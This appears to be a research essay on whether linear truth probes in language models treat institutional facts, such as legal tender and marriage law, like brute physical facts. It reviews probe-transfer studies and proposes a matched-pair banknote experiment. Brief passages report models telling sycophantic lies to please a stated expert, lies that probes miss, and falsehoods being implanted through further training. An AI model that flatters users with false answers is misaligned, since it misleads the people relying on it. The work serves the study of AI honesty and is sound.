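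This count depends mostly on treating which country a city is in as an institutional fact. Lviv shows why that makes sense. Since 1900 it has been in Austria-Hungary, Poland, the Soviet Union and Ukraine, although its location has not changed. Whether a city lies inside a given line is a matter of geometry, but the city is in a particular country only because people accept that line as a border. Similarly, which press printed a banknote is a brute fact, but the note is legal tender only because people accept a rule about notes from that press.

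Marks and Tegmark wanted uncontroversial statements and used only cities in "widely-recognized countries". But one of the two examples they print from this set is "The city of Sevastopol is in Ukraine", labeled true. Russia has governed Sevastopol since annexing Crimea in 2014, while most states still regard the city as Ukrainian, so measuring the city's position can't show whether the label is right.

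Statements about cities are common in this field. The probe that failed on sentences containing "not" was trained on sentences like "The city of Paris is in France", and *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025) explains its notation with "The city of Riga is in Latvia". A direction that researchers call factual may therefore come largely from institutional facts. But it may not be specific to them, because a model could store the link between Riga and Latvia in the same way as the link between iron and rust.

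CounterFact also leans toward institutional facts. Of the eight relations with the most examples, only "continent" is close to a brute fact. Vicidomini also used a control set of 45 pairs of statements about well-known facts, covering capitals, currencies, chemical symbols and authorship. Capitals and currencies are institutional facts, chemical symbols are a convention among chemists, and only authorship depends mainly on what somebody did.

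FLEED's empirical set mixes institutional and brute facts. Ying and colleagues asked Google's Gemini 3 Pro for true claims about the world from varied fields such as geography, science and history. Their prompt gave three examples: Paris is the capital of France, the Earth orbits around the Sun, and humans have 23 pairs of chromosomes. They don't report results separately for each kind of fact, so a probe's score on "empirical truth" averages over both kinds in unknown proportions.

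Brute statements are easier to find in a collection that Bürger and colleagues curated in 2024, which *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) also uses. The collection covers classes of animals and general scientific facts, as well as cities, Spanish words, inventors and the symbols of chemical elements.

### What would go wrong in a naive comparison

The quickest experiment would be to train one probe on those scientific facts and another on the cities, then compare their scores and how well each transfers to the other set. The results would probably differ, but the reasons might be unrelated to institutions.

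Differences in topic and sentence form are one problem, because they can be much larger in a model's activations than the difference between true and false statements. When Marks and Tegmark plotted the activations for their statements about companies, they saw three clusters, one for each sentence template.

The datasets also differ in how well wording alone predicts whether a statement is true. Garg's wording classifiers scored 46% on the cities, about the same as guessing, partly because Marks and Tegmark chose the false countries so that each country appeared about as often in false statements as in true ones. The same method scored 65% on the Spanish translations and 62% on the common claims, and was almost perfect on the number comparisons. Anyone who used the numbers as the brute set and the cities as the institutional set would therefore be comparing scores with very different baselines.

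Word frequency is harder to remove, because models learn which words tend to occur together. Marks and Tegmark note that LLaMA-13B's top prediction for the next word after "China is not a country in" is "Asia", which makes the sentence false. Texts about the dollar presumably mention its legal status much more often than its fibres. If true statements of one kind are more familiar than those of the other, a probe that partly tracks familiarity will score better on the more familiar kind.

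A related problem is how much the model knows. Vicidomini gave a small open model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, the beginnings of 200 CounterFact statements, and it completed only 32% of them correctly. Many concern obscure matters, such as the mother tongue of a minor historical figure. Suppose a probe is right 95% of the time about facts the model knows and 50% of the time about the rest. If the model knows 90% of the brute facts and 32% of the institutional ones, the probe's accuracy will be:

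brute: 0.90 × 0.95 + 0.10 × 0.50 = 0.905

institutional: 0.32 × 0.95 + 0.68 × 0.50 = 0.644

The gap is 26 percentage points, but the probe works equally well on both kinds of fact when the model can answer correctly.

In Marks and Tegmark's datasets, the kind of fact also coincides with the kind of task. A model has to recall where a city is or what a Spanish word means, but it can compare two numbers by computation. A comment on the LessWrong post *how well do truth probes generalise* reports that probes on LLaMA-2-13B seemed to transfer better between the cities and translations datasets than between either of them and the number comparisons. This could be because city and translation facts are both institutional or because both require recall, and these datasets cannot distinguish the two explanations.

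Finally, some labels may be wrong, and this may happen more often for institutional facts than for brute facts. *The Effect of Scaling, Retrieval Augmentation and Form on the Factual Consistency* (2023) counted 280 duplicates among ParaRel's 900 entries for official languages and dropped the relation, because a country can have more than one official language. Finland, for example, has Finnish and Swedish. If a dataset's builders pick a "false" language at random for such a country, they may pick another of its official languages.

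### Matched pairs about one object

Most of these problems are smaller if the institutional and the brute statement are about the same object. Vicidomini uses what he calls minimal pairs, such as "The Sun is a star" and "The Sun is a planet", which differ in one word and in whether they are true. Such pairs can also vary the kind of fact. In the frame "The ___ is a ___ note", the first gap takes the name of a banknote and the second takes one of four adjectives. "Cotton" and "plastic" describe the note's material, while "valid" and "withdrawn" describe its legal status where it was issued.

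| Banknote | cotton | plastic | valid | withdrawn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20-euro note | true | false | true | false |
| Turner £20 (the current British design) | false | true | true | false |
| Adam Smith £20 (the design before it) | true | false | false | true |
| Romanian 2,000-lei note of 1999 | false | true | false | true |

Each adjective is true of two notes and false of two. For each note, one statement about its material is true and one is false, and the same goes for its legal status. Seeing "valid" or "Romanian" in a sentence therefore doesn't help in guessing whether it is true without knowing something about the note. The topic, sentence form and length are also nearly the same for both kinds of fact. A transfer test should use different notes for training and testing. A real experiment would need hundreds of objects, but many things have both physical and legal properties,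 such as a woman who is tall and married or an island that is rocky and British.

All the sentences should also end in the same way. Vicidomini compared statements with and without a final full stop, using the activation at the last token. Without the full stop, that token is part of the answer, and true and false statements were slightly separable even before the first layer (an AUROC of 0.534, averaged over six models). With the full stop, the AUROC at that point was exactly 0.5, as expected when every statement ends in the same token.

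Even when the statements are matched, the model may not have learned both facts about a note. It may well have learned that the 20-euro note is valid but not that Romania printed a plastic note in 1999. The experimenter can first have the model complete each statement, then keep only the notes for which it gets both the material and the legal status right.

The adjectives are a harder problem to fix, because a probe for the kind of fact could learn only that "valid" and "withdrawn" are legal words. Testing it on new objects with new adjectives, such as "married" and "British", would make it harder for the probe to rely on legal vocabulary, but those words are still more social than "cotton". A useful control would be adjectives that are social but do not describe a status, such as "popular" or "famous". A woman is famous because many people know of her, not because a rule makes her so. If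 the probe grouped "famous" with "married", it would probably have learned to detect talk about society rather than institutional facts.

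## Whether one truth direction serves different kinds of fact

Nobody has yet run the banknote comparison, but several groups have tested whether a probe trained on one kind of true statement works on another. Ying and colleagues ran the broadest of these tests in February 2026, using FLEED's five types of truth. They argue for a "truthfulness spectrum hypothesis", which holds that a model's activations contain some directions that separate true from false for almost every kind of statement, some that do so for only one kind, and many in between.

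### Transfer among five types of truth

Ying and colleagues mainly used Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, a chat model from Meta. They wrote prompts in which a user asked for a fact, used a statement from the dataset as the model's reply, and averaged the layer 33 activations over that reply. For the ethical items, the user instead described an action and the reply was "This is wrong" or "This is not wrong". They trained a logistic probe on each of the five types and tested each probe on all five.

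Every probe scored an AUROC above 0.95 on new statements of the type it was trained on, and all transferred well to the other types. For example, a probe trained on definitions scored 0.99 on empirical statements. These scores may be slightly too high, because Ying and colleagues chose the layer and kind of probe that transferred best on these same datasets.

The probes almost entirely failed on two datasets of lies, with AUROCs of about 0.55. One dataset covers sycophantic lying, in which a model changes its answer to please the user. Ying and colleagues asked the model multiple-choice questions, mostly in science and mathematics, and then asked them again on behalf of an invented expert who named a preferred answer. The model switched to the expert's answer 8.5% of the time, and Ying and colleagues counted each switch as a lie. They paired each lie with a control in which the same expert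 preferred the model's original answer to the same question.

Part of this failure seems to come from the training that turns a text predictor into a chat assistant. In a comparison with slightly different probe settings, probes trained on four of the FLEED types scored 0.74 on sycophantic lies in the 70-billion-parameter model before that training and 0.62 after it.

In the other dataset, the user tells the model to pretend to be a dishonest person. A true statement then violates the user's expectation, so Ying and colleagues labeled true statements as lies and false ones as honest. A probe that tracked literal truth would have ranked these statements almost perfectly backwards, giving an AUROC near 0. A score near 0.5 means the probe tracked neither literal truth nor the user's expectation.

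Both failures occurred on datasets that differ from FLEED in the situation in which the model generates text, and neither has much to do with the kind of fact. A single probe trained on all the datasets, including the lies, did about as well on each one as the best specialised probe.

### What fiction and ethics suggest about institutions

Institutional facts seem closer to ordinary empirical facts than fictional facts do, since a statement about Frodo describes someone who doesn't exist. FLEED's ethical labels already follow common opinion, and its empirical set includes some institutional facts. If a probe trained on definitions can rank statements about Peter Pan correctly, it would be surprising if it failed on statements about presidents.

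But a high score on a mixed set says little about a minority within it. Suppose that one in seven of the true empirical statements is institutional, and one in seven of the false ones. Suppose also that a probe ranks all the other statements perfectly and gives the institutional ones middling scores unrelated to their truth. It then makes mistakes only when it compares two institutional statements. That happens in 1 of 49 comparisons, and it gets half of those right by luck:

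AUROC = 1 − ½ × (1/7)² ≈ 0.99

The definitional probe got this score on the empirical set, so it could still have been useless on institutional facts, although nothing suggests that it was.

The success with fiction could also arise because a probe detects whether a statement agrees with what the model has read. Many texts say that Frodo carried the Ring, so the probe would rank that statement highly. It would rank "the dollar is legal tender in the United States" highly for the same reason. This would count as transfer, but it would not be evidence that the model represents what makes either statement true.

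Two other transfers cross from brute to institutional facts, although the researchers weren't looking for that. Marks and Tegmark found one, from number comparisons to Spanish translations. Poulis and colleagues found the other in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They trained a probe on one-operation equations, such as "37 + 15 = 52", and tested it on statements about which country a city is in, including negated and joined ones. At layer 25 it scored 0.96 on average. This is the best published evidence that the two kinds of fact share a truth direction, but it would be stronger if the brute facts were physical, like a banknote's cotton content.

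### Why directions can look unrelated and still agree

Other researchers have concluded that there is no general truth direction at all. Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, trained probes on seven question-answering datasets to predict whether a model's own answers were correct. They compared the probes by cosine similarity, which is 1 for two directions that coincide and 0 for two at right angles:

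cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

Most pairs of probes had a cosine below 0.5. In *Correctness Is a Direction*, Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026) found no cosine above about 0.31 between probes for science questions, biology questions and TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite popular misconceptions.

Ying and colleagues object that the ordinary cosine gives every dimension equal weight. Their activations have 8,192 numbers, but most of the variation lies along fewer than 100 directions. Two probes can differ greatly in the remaining dimensions without ever disagreeing about a statement. Their alternative weights each dimension by how much it varies:

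cos_Σ(a, b) = aᵀΣb / (√(aᵀΣa) √(bᵀΣb))

Here Σ is the covariance matrix of the test activations, which records how much each number varies and which numbers vary together. For example, suppose each activation has two numbers that vary independently, the first with a variance of 100 and the second with a variance of 1. The probes a = (1, 1) and b = (1, −1) are at right angles, so their ordinary cosine is 0, but their weighted cosine is (100 − 1) / (100 + 1) = 0.98. A statement with activation (20, 1) scores 21 on a and 19 on b.

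Across pairs of datasets, the weighted cosine explained 98% of the variation in transfer AUROC (R² = 0.98), compared with 56% for the ordinary cosine. The close fit is less remarkable because the weighted cosine is mathematically the same as the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test statements. A probe whose scores closely match those of a nearly perfect probe on a dataset will also do well there. The measure is still useful because it shows that a low ordinary cosine between a "cotton" probe and a "legal tender" probe would prove very little.

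This objection doesn't apply to one of Azizian and colleagues' findings. They trained a probe on six of their tasks and tested it on the seventh, and it did substantially worse than a probe trained on the seventh. Ying and colleagues' successful joint probe was trained on examples from every dataset on which they tested it. Both results can be right, since a direction that works everywhere may exist even if no selection of other tasks is enough to find it. Azizian and colleagues' tasks, which ranged from biology questions to school arithmetic, also varied more than FLEED's types. Probes did transfer among their general-knowledge datasets, and such datasets usually contain both institutional and brute facts.

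### Shared and separate directions in the same model

A probe trained on two kinds of fact can classify both correctly even if they have no truth direction in common. Suppose a true statement about fibres sits at (3, 0) and a false one at (−3, 0), while a true statement about legal status sits at (0, 3) and a false one at (0, −3). A probe trained only on fibres has the direction (1, 0) and gives both legal statements a score of 0. A probe trained on both kinds learns the direction (1, 1), which classifies all four statements correctly but is just the sum of two separate directions.

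Ying and colleagues used erasure to investigate what different types really share. In one experiment, they trained a probe on all the datasets together and found its direction v, scaled to length 1. They then removed that direction from every activation x:

x′ = x − (v · x)v

They trained a new probe on what was left, removed its direction too, and repeated the process. The first direction classified every dataset with at least 85% accuracy, and the next few also worked well across datasets. After removing the shared directions, they trained probes on one dataset at a time. These probes still found directions that were accurate on their own dataset but close to chance on the others.

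In another experiment, Ying and colleagues erased everything that a linear probe could use to tell true from false in one type, then trained new probes on the other types. These probes remained nearly perfect on their own types, so no type depended entirely on the erased information. Probes still transferred between some pairs of types, but their accuracy fell to chance for others. When Ying and colleagues fitted a simple model of which datasets share which directions, directions shared by three to six datasets received most of the weight.

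The truth directions for institutional and brute facts probably overlap only partly. If so, finding one direction that works for both would not rule out others that work for only one.

The direction that separates true from false statements across the widest range of topics also need not be the one the model uses. Ying and colleagues added various directions at layer 15 of a smaller model, Llama-3.1-8B, as it processed 1,024 factual questions. They measured the change in log P(correct) − log P(incorrect), using an answer of the same type from another question as the incorrect option. Directions specific to one dataset raised this difference by 0.05 on average, which improves the odds of the correct answer by about 5%. The general direction lowered it by 0.07.

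These effects are small, and the general direction may have done badly because the data used to find it included sycophantic lies. The direction specific to sycophancy did even more harm. Still, the result is a reason not to infer from one successful probe that a model uses the same internal process for both kinds of fact.

### A truth axis for each relation

Vicidomini (July 2026) worked with much narrower categories than FLEED's. For each of his minimal pairs, he subtracted the false sentence's activation from the true one's. He then looked for the direction v along which these differences dᵢ are largest overall:

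v = the unit vector that maximises Σᵢ (v · dᵢ)²

He calls this direction the truth axis. Finding it doesn't require knowing which sentence in each pair is true, only that they differ in truth. Labels are needed afterwards to decide which end of the axis means "true". He compared the axis with a logistic probe on Qwen2.5-1.5B:

| Statements | AUROC of the axis | AUROC of the logistic probe |
|---|---|---|
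| 45 pairs of well-known facts | 0.938 | 0.989 |
| 250 pairs from CounterFact | 0.792 | 0.854 |
| 250 pairs from CounterFact and TruthfulQA | 0.638 | 0.841 |

Vicidomini attributes the large gap on the mixed material mainly to its variety, because one axis has to work for statements whose truth directions differ, whereas the full probe can combine those directions. But a logistic probe has only one set of weights, so it is also a single direction, and it scored 0.841 on the mixture. The result therefore shows only that the direction of largest difference works poorly on mixed material. The two datasets also differ in format, which Vicidomini gives as a reason not to mix them.

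He then found a separate axis for each of 33 CounterFact relations, such as citizenship or official language, in 14 models with up to about 3 billion parameters. For each model, he computed the cosine between every pair of axes, 528 in all, and measured how strongly these cosines correlated between models. The correlation was positive for all 91 pairs of models.

Noise limits how well two tables can agree, so he divided each correlation by √(r_A r_B), where r_A and r_B are the two models' reliabilities. A model's reliability is the correlation between tables built for it from different samples of sentences. With reliabilities of 0.90 and 0.85, the ceiling is 0.87, and an observed correlation of 0.70 becomes 0.80. After this correction, the mean agreement was 0.798 across relations that the models handled reasonably well. The models' early layers showed almost no agreement, so shared vocabulary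 is unlikely to explain this result.

An agreement of 0.798 means that the models arrange the relations in similar ways, not that the truth axes within a model have a cosine of 0.798. Two models could agree perfectly whether they both place citizenship close to official language or far from it.

Comparing the relations' axes three at a time gives more evidence of how much they share. If three axes all lie close to one common direction, the product of their three pairwise cosines is positive, whichever end of each axis counts as "true". If the axes were unrelated, about half of these products would be negative. Vicidomini found that between 1.7% and 30.5% were negative, depending on the model.

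The second figure measures how far one common direction stands out. A direction's strength can be defined as the sum of its squared cosines with the 33 axes. Vicidomini's figures imply that the strongest direction in each model was at least 2.7 times as strong as the next one at right angles to it. Together, these results suggest that the relations share a substantial truth direction, but that it doesn't fully account for the axes in any model. Some of the misalignment is probably noise, because the figures include relations the models know very little about.

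### Sorting the relations by kind

Vicidomini released a file for each model with the cosine between every two relations and the AUROC of each relation's axis on every other relation. The paper prints neither table and does not sort the relations into institutional and brute. Anyone could do so, ideally deciding on the labels before looking at the numbers. The simplest measure would be:

D = mean cosine within a kind − mean cosine between kinds

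If the kind of fact matters, D should be clearly above 0. To check whether chance could explain the result, one would shuffle the labels thousands of times and count how often the shuffled D is at least as large as the original. The same calculation works with the transfer scores.

The main obstacle is that statements about official languages, mother tongues and languages spoken all end in the name of a language, so their axes may be similar for that reason alone. A sharper test would compare the official-language axis with the axes for citizenship and mother tongue. Citizenship is also institutional but has a different sort of answer, while mother tongue has the same sort of answer but isn't institutional. The official-language axis should be closer to the citizenship axis if the kind of fact matters more, and closer to the mother-tongue axis if the sort of answer does.

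One early result in the paper is weak evidence that brute and institutional facts have different truth directions. In a round with eight relations, a Qwen model's axis for "continent", the only one of the eight that is close to brute, pointed the opposite way from its axes for the language relations. But two of the three language relations aren't institutional, and the sentences in that round had no final full stop, so the activations partly reflected the answer word itself. Vicidomini also found that the signs of the axes in that round were unstable, so the difference in direction may not hold up.

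CounterFact has too few brute relations for a convincing test. If a model is accurate on 24 relations and one of them is brute, there are only 24 ways to assign the labels, so the lowest possible p-value is 1/24, or about 0.04. The test needs more brute relations, such as what metal a coin contains or how many legs an animal has.

Vicidomini has registered a related prediction but not yet tested it. He expects arithmetic statements to fit the shared arrangement, but less closely than facts a model has to recall.

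### Differences that have nothing to do with institutions

Truth directions can also diverge when the kind of fact stays the same. Negation is the oldest example. In 2024, Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler explained why probes trained on sentences without "not" fail on sentences with it. Let t_A be the difference between the average activations of true and false affirmative statements, and let t_N be the same difference for negated statements. They distinguished two directions:

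t_G ∝ t_A + t_N (general truth)

t_P ∝ t_A − t_N (polarity)

For example, if t_A = (1, 2) and t_N = (1, −2), then t_G points along the first dimension and t_P along the second. A probe trained only on affirmative sentences finds the direction (1, 2). The probe gives a true negated statement at (1, −2) a score of −3 and so classifies the statement as false. When Vicidomini repeated the experiment in Qwen2.5-1.5B, an affirmative axis scored 0.981 on affirmative statements and 0.079 on negated ones, while the general direction scored 0.954 on negated statements.

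Poulis and colleagues showed that the balance between the two directions depends on the layer. At layer 7 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, polarity accounted for about 38% of the truth-related variation and general truth for about 10%. The two were equal at layer 12, which Bürger and colleagues had studied, and general truth dominated in the middle layers. The model's size and quality also matter. In *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, Bao and colleagues (2025) trained probes on affirmative statements about six topics. The probes failed on the negated statements for every topic in Llama-2-7B but beat chance for every topic in Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct.

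Difficulty also matters. Poulis and colleagues wrote statements such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany", followed by a list of five cities. A probe trained on these statements scored 0.82 on them, but a probe trained on lists of two cities scored only 0.57. Transfer failed even though both sets are institutional, since both are about which cities are in which countries. Poulis and colleagues think that the model can handle short lists by comparing two recalled facts but has to count for longer ones.

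Even the framing of the question can change the truth direction. Putting "Is the following correct?" before simple statements about cities produced directions almost at right angles to the original ones, at least as measured by ordinary cosine similarity.

If a probe trained on claims about what banknotes are made of fails on claims about whether they are legal tender, the failure would therefore mean little without tests of transfer within each kind of fact. The experimenter would also need to know how well the same probe works on, say, claims about the weights of animals. If it does just as badly there, the institutional nature of legal tender is not the reason for the failure. These tests should cover many layers, because Poulis and colleagues found that truth becomes readable at much later layers for arithmetic than for simple facts about cities.

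### Statements that are neither true nor false

All the tests so far treat each statement as either true or false. In *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad argue that probes need a third option for statements that a model has no good reason to accept or reject. These include contested claims and statements about things missing from the training data. To produce clear cases, they made up names, as in "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate". They trained separate probes for "true", "false" and "neither". Across 16 models, they found a distinct signal for "neither", and the signals for truth and falsehood were not mirror images.

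Two kinds of fact could therefore share a signal for truth but not one for falsehood. "This note is legal tender" might be false because a parliament has withdrawn the note, or because the object is a bus ticket. A brute statement about cotton cannot be false in the first way. An ordinary probe has only one axis, so it cannot show whether the truth signal or the falsehood signal differs.

*Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (Dies, Maynard and colleagues, 2025) puts fictional statements in the "neither" category, whereas Ying and colleagues label them true or false. The choice made little difference for real places. When Dies and colleagues retrained their probes with fictional statements counted as true, the classification typically changed for fewer than 2% of the true statements about real cities that the probes had previously classified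 correctly.

The models' own answers were less stable. When 100 fictional statements about cities came before the question, the typical model stopped endorsing 27% of the true city statements it had endorsed before. With statements about made-up cities, the figure was just over half.

Dies and colleagues then looked for patterns in the true statements that their tests had overturned. Political ambiguity, as in whether the village of Dededo is in Guam, was a pattern in 6 of 21 models. This is weak evidence that some institutional facts are less secure than others, but not that institutional facts are less secure in general, because obscure words and technical terms were more common patterns, found in 15 and 12 models.

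### Results that would count for or against a shared direction

The table gives hypothetical results for an experiment with matched statements about materials and legal status, restricted to facts that the model knows.

| Result | What it would suggest |
|---|---|
| Probes score 0.97 within each kind and 0.95 across kinds, in both directions | Strong evidence for a shared direction |
| Probes score 0.60 across kinds, and also 0.60 between different topics of the same kind | No evidence about institutions, since topic or difficulty could explain the failure |
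| Probes score 0.60 across kinds but 0.95 between topics of the same kind | Evidence that the main truth directions differ by kind |
| A probe trained on both kinds scores 0.95, but probes trained on one kind fail on the other | Compatible with a weak shared direction or with two separate ones added together |
| Erasing the truth information for materials makes legal truth unreadable as well | Strong evidence that the two kinds share nearly all their truth information |
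| After the same erasure, legal truth is still readable | Evidence that legal truth has some directions of its own, though the kinds may share others |

The third result would be the most interesting, but it is fairly unlikely for simple, uncontroversial facts, because truth directions transfer from arithmetic to cities. Even the first result wouldn't show whether the model uses the shared direction. To test that, an experimenter could add the direction learned from statements about materials to the activations for false statements about legal status, and check whether the model then labels them true. Two controls would be adding a random direction of the same size and adding a direction for probable text, like Marks and Tegmark's.

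## Telling truth apart from what people believe

If a probe trained on statements about what banknotes are made of also ranks statements about legal tender correctly, it may have found a direction for truth or one for what people generally accept. People accept both that 20-euro notes contain cotton and that they are legal tender. A researcher can distinguish the two explanations for materials by testing statements that people are wrong about. This is harder for legal tender, because acceptance is part of what makes the statement true.

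### The argument from acceptance

The difficulty can take the form of a short argument:

1. Language models learn mainly from text, and text records what people assert.
2. Nearly everyone can assert a brute claim that is false.
3. An institutional claim is true because the right people accept the right things.
4. So a probe's success on institutional claims cannot by itself show that it tracks truth and not acceptance.

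The claim about text is roughly right. Developers also train models by rewarding correct answers in mathematics and programming, where a popular wrong answer gets no reward, but this training covers few facts about banknotes or marriage. The philosophers Goldstein and Levinstein reject the stronger claim that a system trained only on text cannot represent the outside world, but the argument does not depend on that claim.

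Brute claims that many people get wrong are easy to find, and widespread belief does not make such a claim true. *Judging by the Cover* (2026), a paper on cleaning up truthfulness benchmarks, uses the myths that ostriches bury their heads in sand and that the Great Wall of China is visible from the Moon.

The claim that acceptance makes institutional statements true needs more care, because people are often wrong about institutions too.

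### Popular errors about the law

The law in England and Wales does not recognise "common-law marriage", but many people there think that couples who live together have one, with the same rights as a married couple. In the 2018 British Social Attitudes survey, 46% of respondents believed in it and 41% correctly said that it does not exist, according to the University of Exeter's *46% of us are under the wrong impression* (2019). Cohabiting couples, whose own rights are at stake, were about as likely to be wrong (48%) as married ones (49%). In 2000, 56% of adults believed in it, according to The Conversation's *Common law marriage a myth nearing its end*.

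That majority's belief did not make anyone legally married. If someone in England or Wales dies without a will, a partner who was not their spouse or civil partner inherits nothing automatically, however long the couple lived together. The Ministry of Justice's *A fairer end to relationships* (2026) proposes giving some rights to couples who have lived together for at least three years or who share a child. If Parliament agrees, some beliefs that are now false will become true, but only because the law has changed.

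These errors are compatible with the idea that acceptance creates institutional facts, because the relevant acceptance here is by registrars, judges and other officials. Most of the public defers to the law on who is married, and the mistaken respondents were wrong about the law. Similarly, people who think Sydney is the capital of Australia cannot make it so, because Australia's institutions treat Canberra as the capital.

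"Acceptance" in the argument can therefore mean general opinion about a statement or the acceptance that keeps an institution going. Truth and general opinion differ when an error is popular. If a probe ranks "Canberra is the capital of Australia" above "Sydney is the capital of Australia", and ranks the true statement higher in hundreds of similar cases, it is not simply tracking general opinion.

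A test on ordinary facts can hardly show whether a probe tracks truth or what people believe. If general opinion is right about 95 of 100 statements, a probe that follows opinion perfectly will be 95% accurate, and only the other five statements can distinguish it from a probe that tracks truth. Marks and Tegmark's uncontroversial statements include almost none that people commonly get wrong.

This test doesn't work for every institutional fact. No authority decides what most Spanish words mean, so if nearly all Spanish speakers took "gato" to mean "dog", it would mean "dog". Only outsiders can be wrong in large numbers, as when English speakers assume that "embarazada" means "embarrassed" (it means "pregnant"). Marks and Tegmark's translation statements are therefore poorly suited to separating truth from the relevant community's opinion, while statements about capitals and marriage law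 are well suited to it.

Even a probe that classified every popular misconception as false might be tracking what courts, encyclopaedias and textbooks accept. No example about an institution's basic rules could rule this out, because official acceptance puts those rules in place. Officials can be wrong about particular cases, such as an undetected forgery, but text seldom records mistakes that nobody has noticed. Brute claims that the authorities got wrong are a better way to separate truth from authoritative acceptance.

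### How a truth direction can arise from text alone

A language model can learn a direction that separates true statements from false ones by training only on text. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025) uses a very small language model to show how this can happen.

Language models may represent truth because true statements tend to appear near other true statements, and false ones near other false ones. Someone who writes that the moon landing was a hoax is more likely than most people to add that the Earth is flat. A model can therefore predict the next words better if it represents whether the text so far is accurate.

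Each of the researchers' training examples has the form x y x′ y′, where x and x′ are subjects, such as "the capital of France", and y and y′ are attributes, such as "Paris". Every subject has one correct attribute. With probability ρ, both attributes are correct, and otherwise both are random.

A model that ignores the first pair has to hedge when it predicts the second attribute. It gives the correct attribute a probability of about ρ, which costs −log₂ ρ bits of accuracy whenever the example is truthful. It leaves only 1 − ρ for everything else, which costs −log₂(1 − ρ) bits whenever the example is random. With a very large number of possible attributes, the average saving from knowing which sort of example it is comes to:

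H(ρ) = −ρ log₂ ρ − (1 − ρ) log₂(1 − ρ)

Knowing whether an example is truthful provides 1 bit of information if half the examples are truthful and about 0.08 bits if 99% are. Training reinforces anything that reduces prediction error, so even the smaller amount can be enough to produce a truth direction.

The model tests whether a subject and attribute form a true pair by comparing the attribute it has memorised with the one in the text. In a simplified version, the subject "France" adds +Paris and −France to the activation. If the text continues with "Paris", this adds +France and −Paris, and the entries cancel. If it continues with "Rome", this adds +Italy and −Rome, so nothing cancels, and the four entries of size 1 form a vector of length √4 = 2.

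The model then rescales every activation to the same length, say 1. Suppose each activation also has an entry that equals 1 for every statement. After rescaling, this entry is still 1 for the true statement but 1/√(4 + 1) ≈ 0.45 for the false one, so a linear probe can separate the two. Ravfogel and colleagues proved that, in their simplest model, no linear probe can separate them at the attribute without rescaling.

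In a slightly more realistic version, with 99% truthful examples, the model memorised the correct attributes within about 1,000 batches of training, but truth became linearly readable only after about 7,500.

Ravfogel and colleagues acknowledge that "true" in this model means only that the attribute is the one that usually goes with the subject in the training data. A truth direction could arise in the same way for the composition of paper and for the law of legal tender. This may partly explain why probes transfer between brute and institutional facts, although the experiments covered only one kind of relation at a time. For the same reason, the model would treat "Sydney" as the true answer if its training text usually gave Sydney as Australia's capital.

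The toy model has no popular errors because its false attributes are random, whereas people who are wrong about Australia's capital mostly say Sydney. In real text, the other claims that appear alongside an error could help a model do better than counting. For example, 60 of 100 web pages might say that common-law marriage exists in England, while 40 deny it. If the 40 are also right about wills, tenancies and taxes, and the 60 are often wrong about them, a model could predict all the pages better by grouping the denial with the accurate claims. But this works only if writers who are accurate about other things reject the error. In 1882 the most careful physicists believed that light travels through a substance called the luminiferous aether, so grouping claims this way would have favoured the mistake.

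Ravfogel and colleagues' evidence that falsehoods cluster in real text is fairly weak. Among events that annotators had given a definite label in a collection of news articles, about 2.1% were labeled certainly false, and pairs of these appeared in the same article twice as often as chance would predict. But this label means that the article presents the event as not having happened, so it would apply to the resignation in an accurate report that a minister did not resign.

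Their experiment with a full-sized model, Llama-3-8B, is better evidence. They had it complete sentences about which language a person speaks. The correct answer was about 4.5 times as probable after true sentences as after two false ones. When they added the difference between the model's average activations for true and false sentences, the correct answer tended to become more probable, even after the false sentences. So Llama-3-8B responds to how truthful the preceding text is, as the theory predicts, though not necessarily through the toy model's mechanism.

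Further training on false text can also change what a model treats as true. Slocum, Minder and colleagues found in *Believe It or Not* (2025) that implanted falsehoods can behave much like genuine knowledge, unless they contradict basic facts about the world.

### Whether prediction rewards truth

Some critics of language models, including Emily Bender and Murray Shanahan, have argued that a system that only predicts the next word has no beliefs about the world. Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, reply that this confuses a goal with the means of reaching it. An investor may care only about profit, but she still needs accurate beliefs about companies to make one. Similarly, distinguishing truth from falsehood may be a good way to predict text.

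Accurate beliefs bring no advantage in some environments and are a handicap in others, so whether language models have beliefs is largely an empirical question.

Their reply is convincing, but it does not settle whether models track truth *instead of* opinion. Knowing the law of inheritance helps a model predict a court judgment about a dead man's estate, while knowing the popular error about that law also helps it predict a post on an advice forum by his partner of 20 years. Training on both texts rewards a model for storing both the law and the error, and a researcher who then fits a probe may find either.

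Labels do not fully solve this problem. Levinstein and Herrmann point out that researchers can train probes only on statements they can label with confidence. Among those statements, the true ones are nearly the same as the ones that are commonly believed or that appear in many textbooks, so a probe that learned one of these other properties would score just as well.

Levinstein and Herrmann's own experiments show that probes can learn something other than truth. They trained probes on a Meta model with about 30 billion parameters, following Azaria and Mitchell's method. The probes were 81 to 83% accurate on scientific facts, but only 37 to 41% accurate on negated versions of such facts. Levinstein and Herrmann then added the original facts and 550 negated statements about companies to the training data, but accuracy on the negated facts rose only to between 53 and 60%. These results do not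 show that the probes had learned popular belief instead.

### Probes that follow someone's opinion

Burns and colleagues' method avoids labels by looking for a direction that gives opposite answers opposite probabilities. But opinions are also consistent in this way. Take the question "Does common-law marriage exist in England?" A probe that follows the law gives "Yes" a probability of 0 and "No" a probability of 1. A probe that follows the popular error gives them 1 and 0. In Burns and colleagues' formula, both probes get the best possible score:

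law: [0 − (1 − 1)]² + min{0, 1}² = 0

popular error: [1 − (1 − 0)]² + min{1, 0}² = 0

Farquhar and colleagues showed that this problem occurs in practice in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (2023). They used positive and negative reviews, and added a sentence to each prompt saying whether a character called Alice thought the review was positive or negative. Burns and colleagues' method and other unsupervised methods then learned to predict Alice's opinion and did badly at predicting the review's actual sentiment. In plots of the activations, the clearest division was between Alice's two opinions, with a smaller division by actual sentiment within each group.

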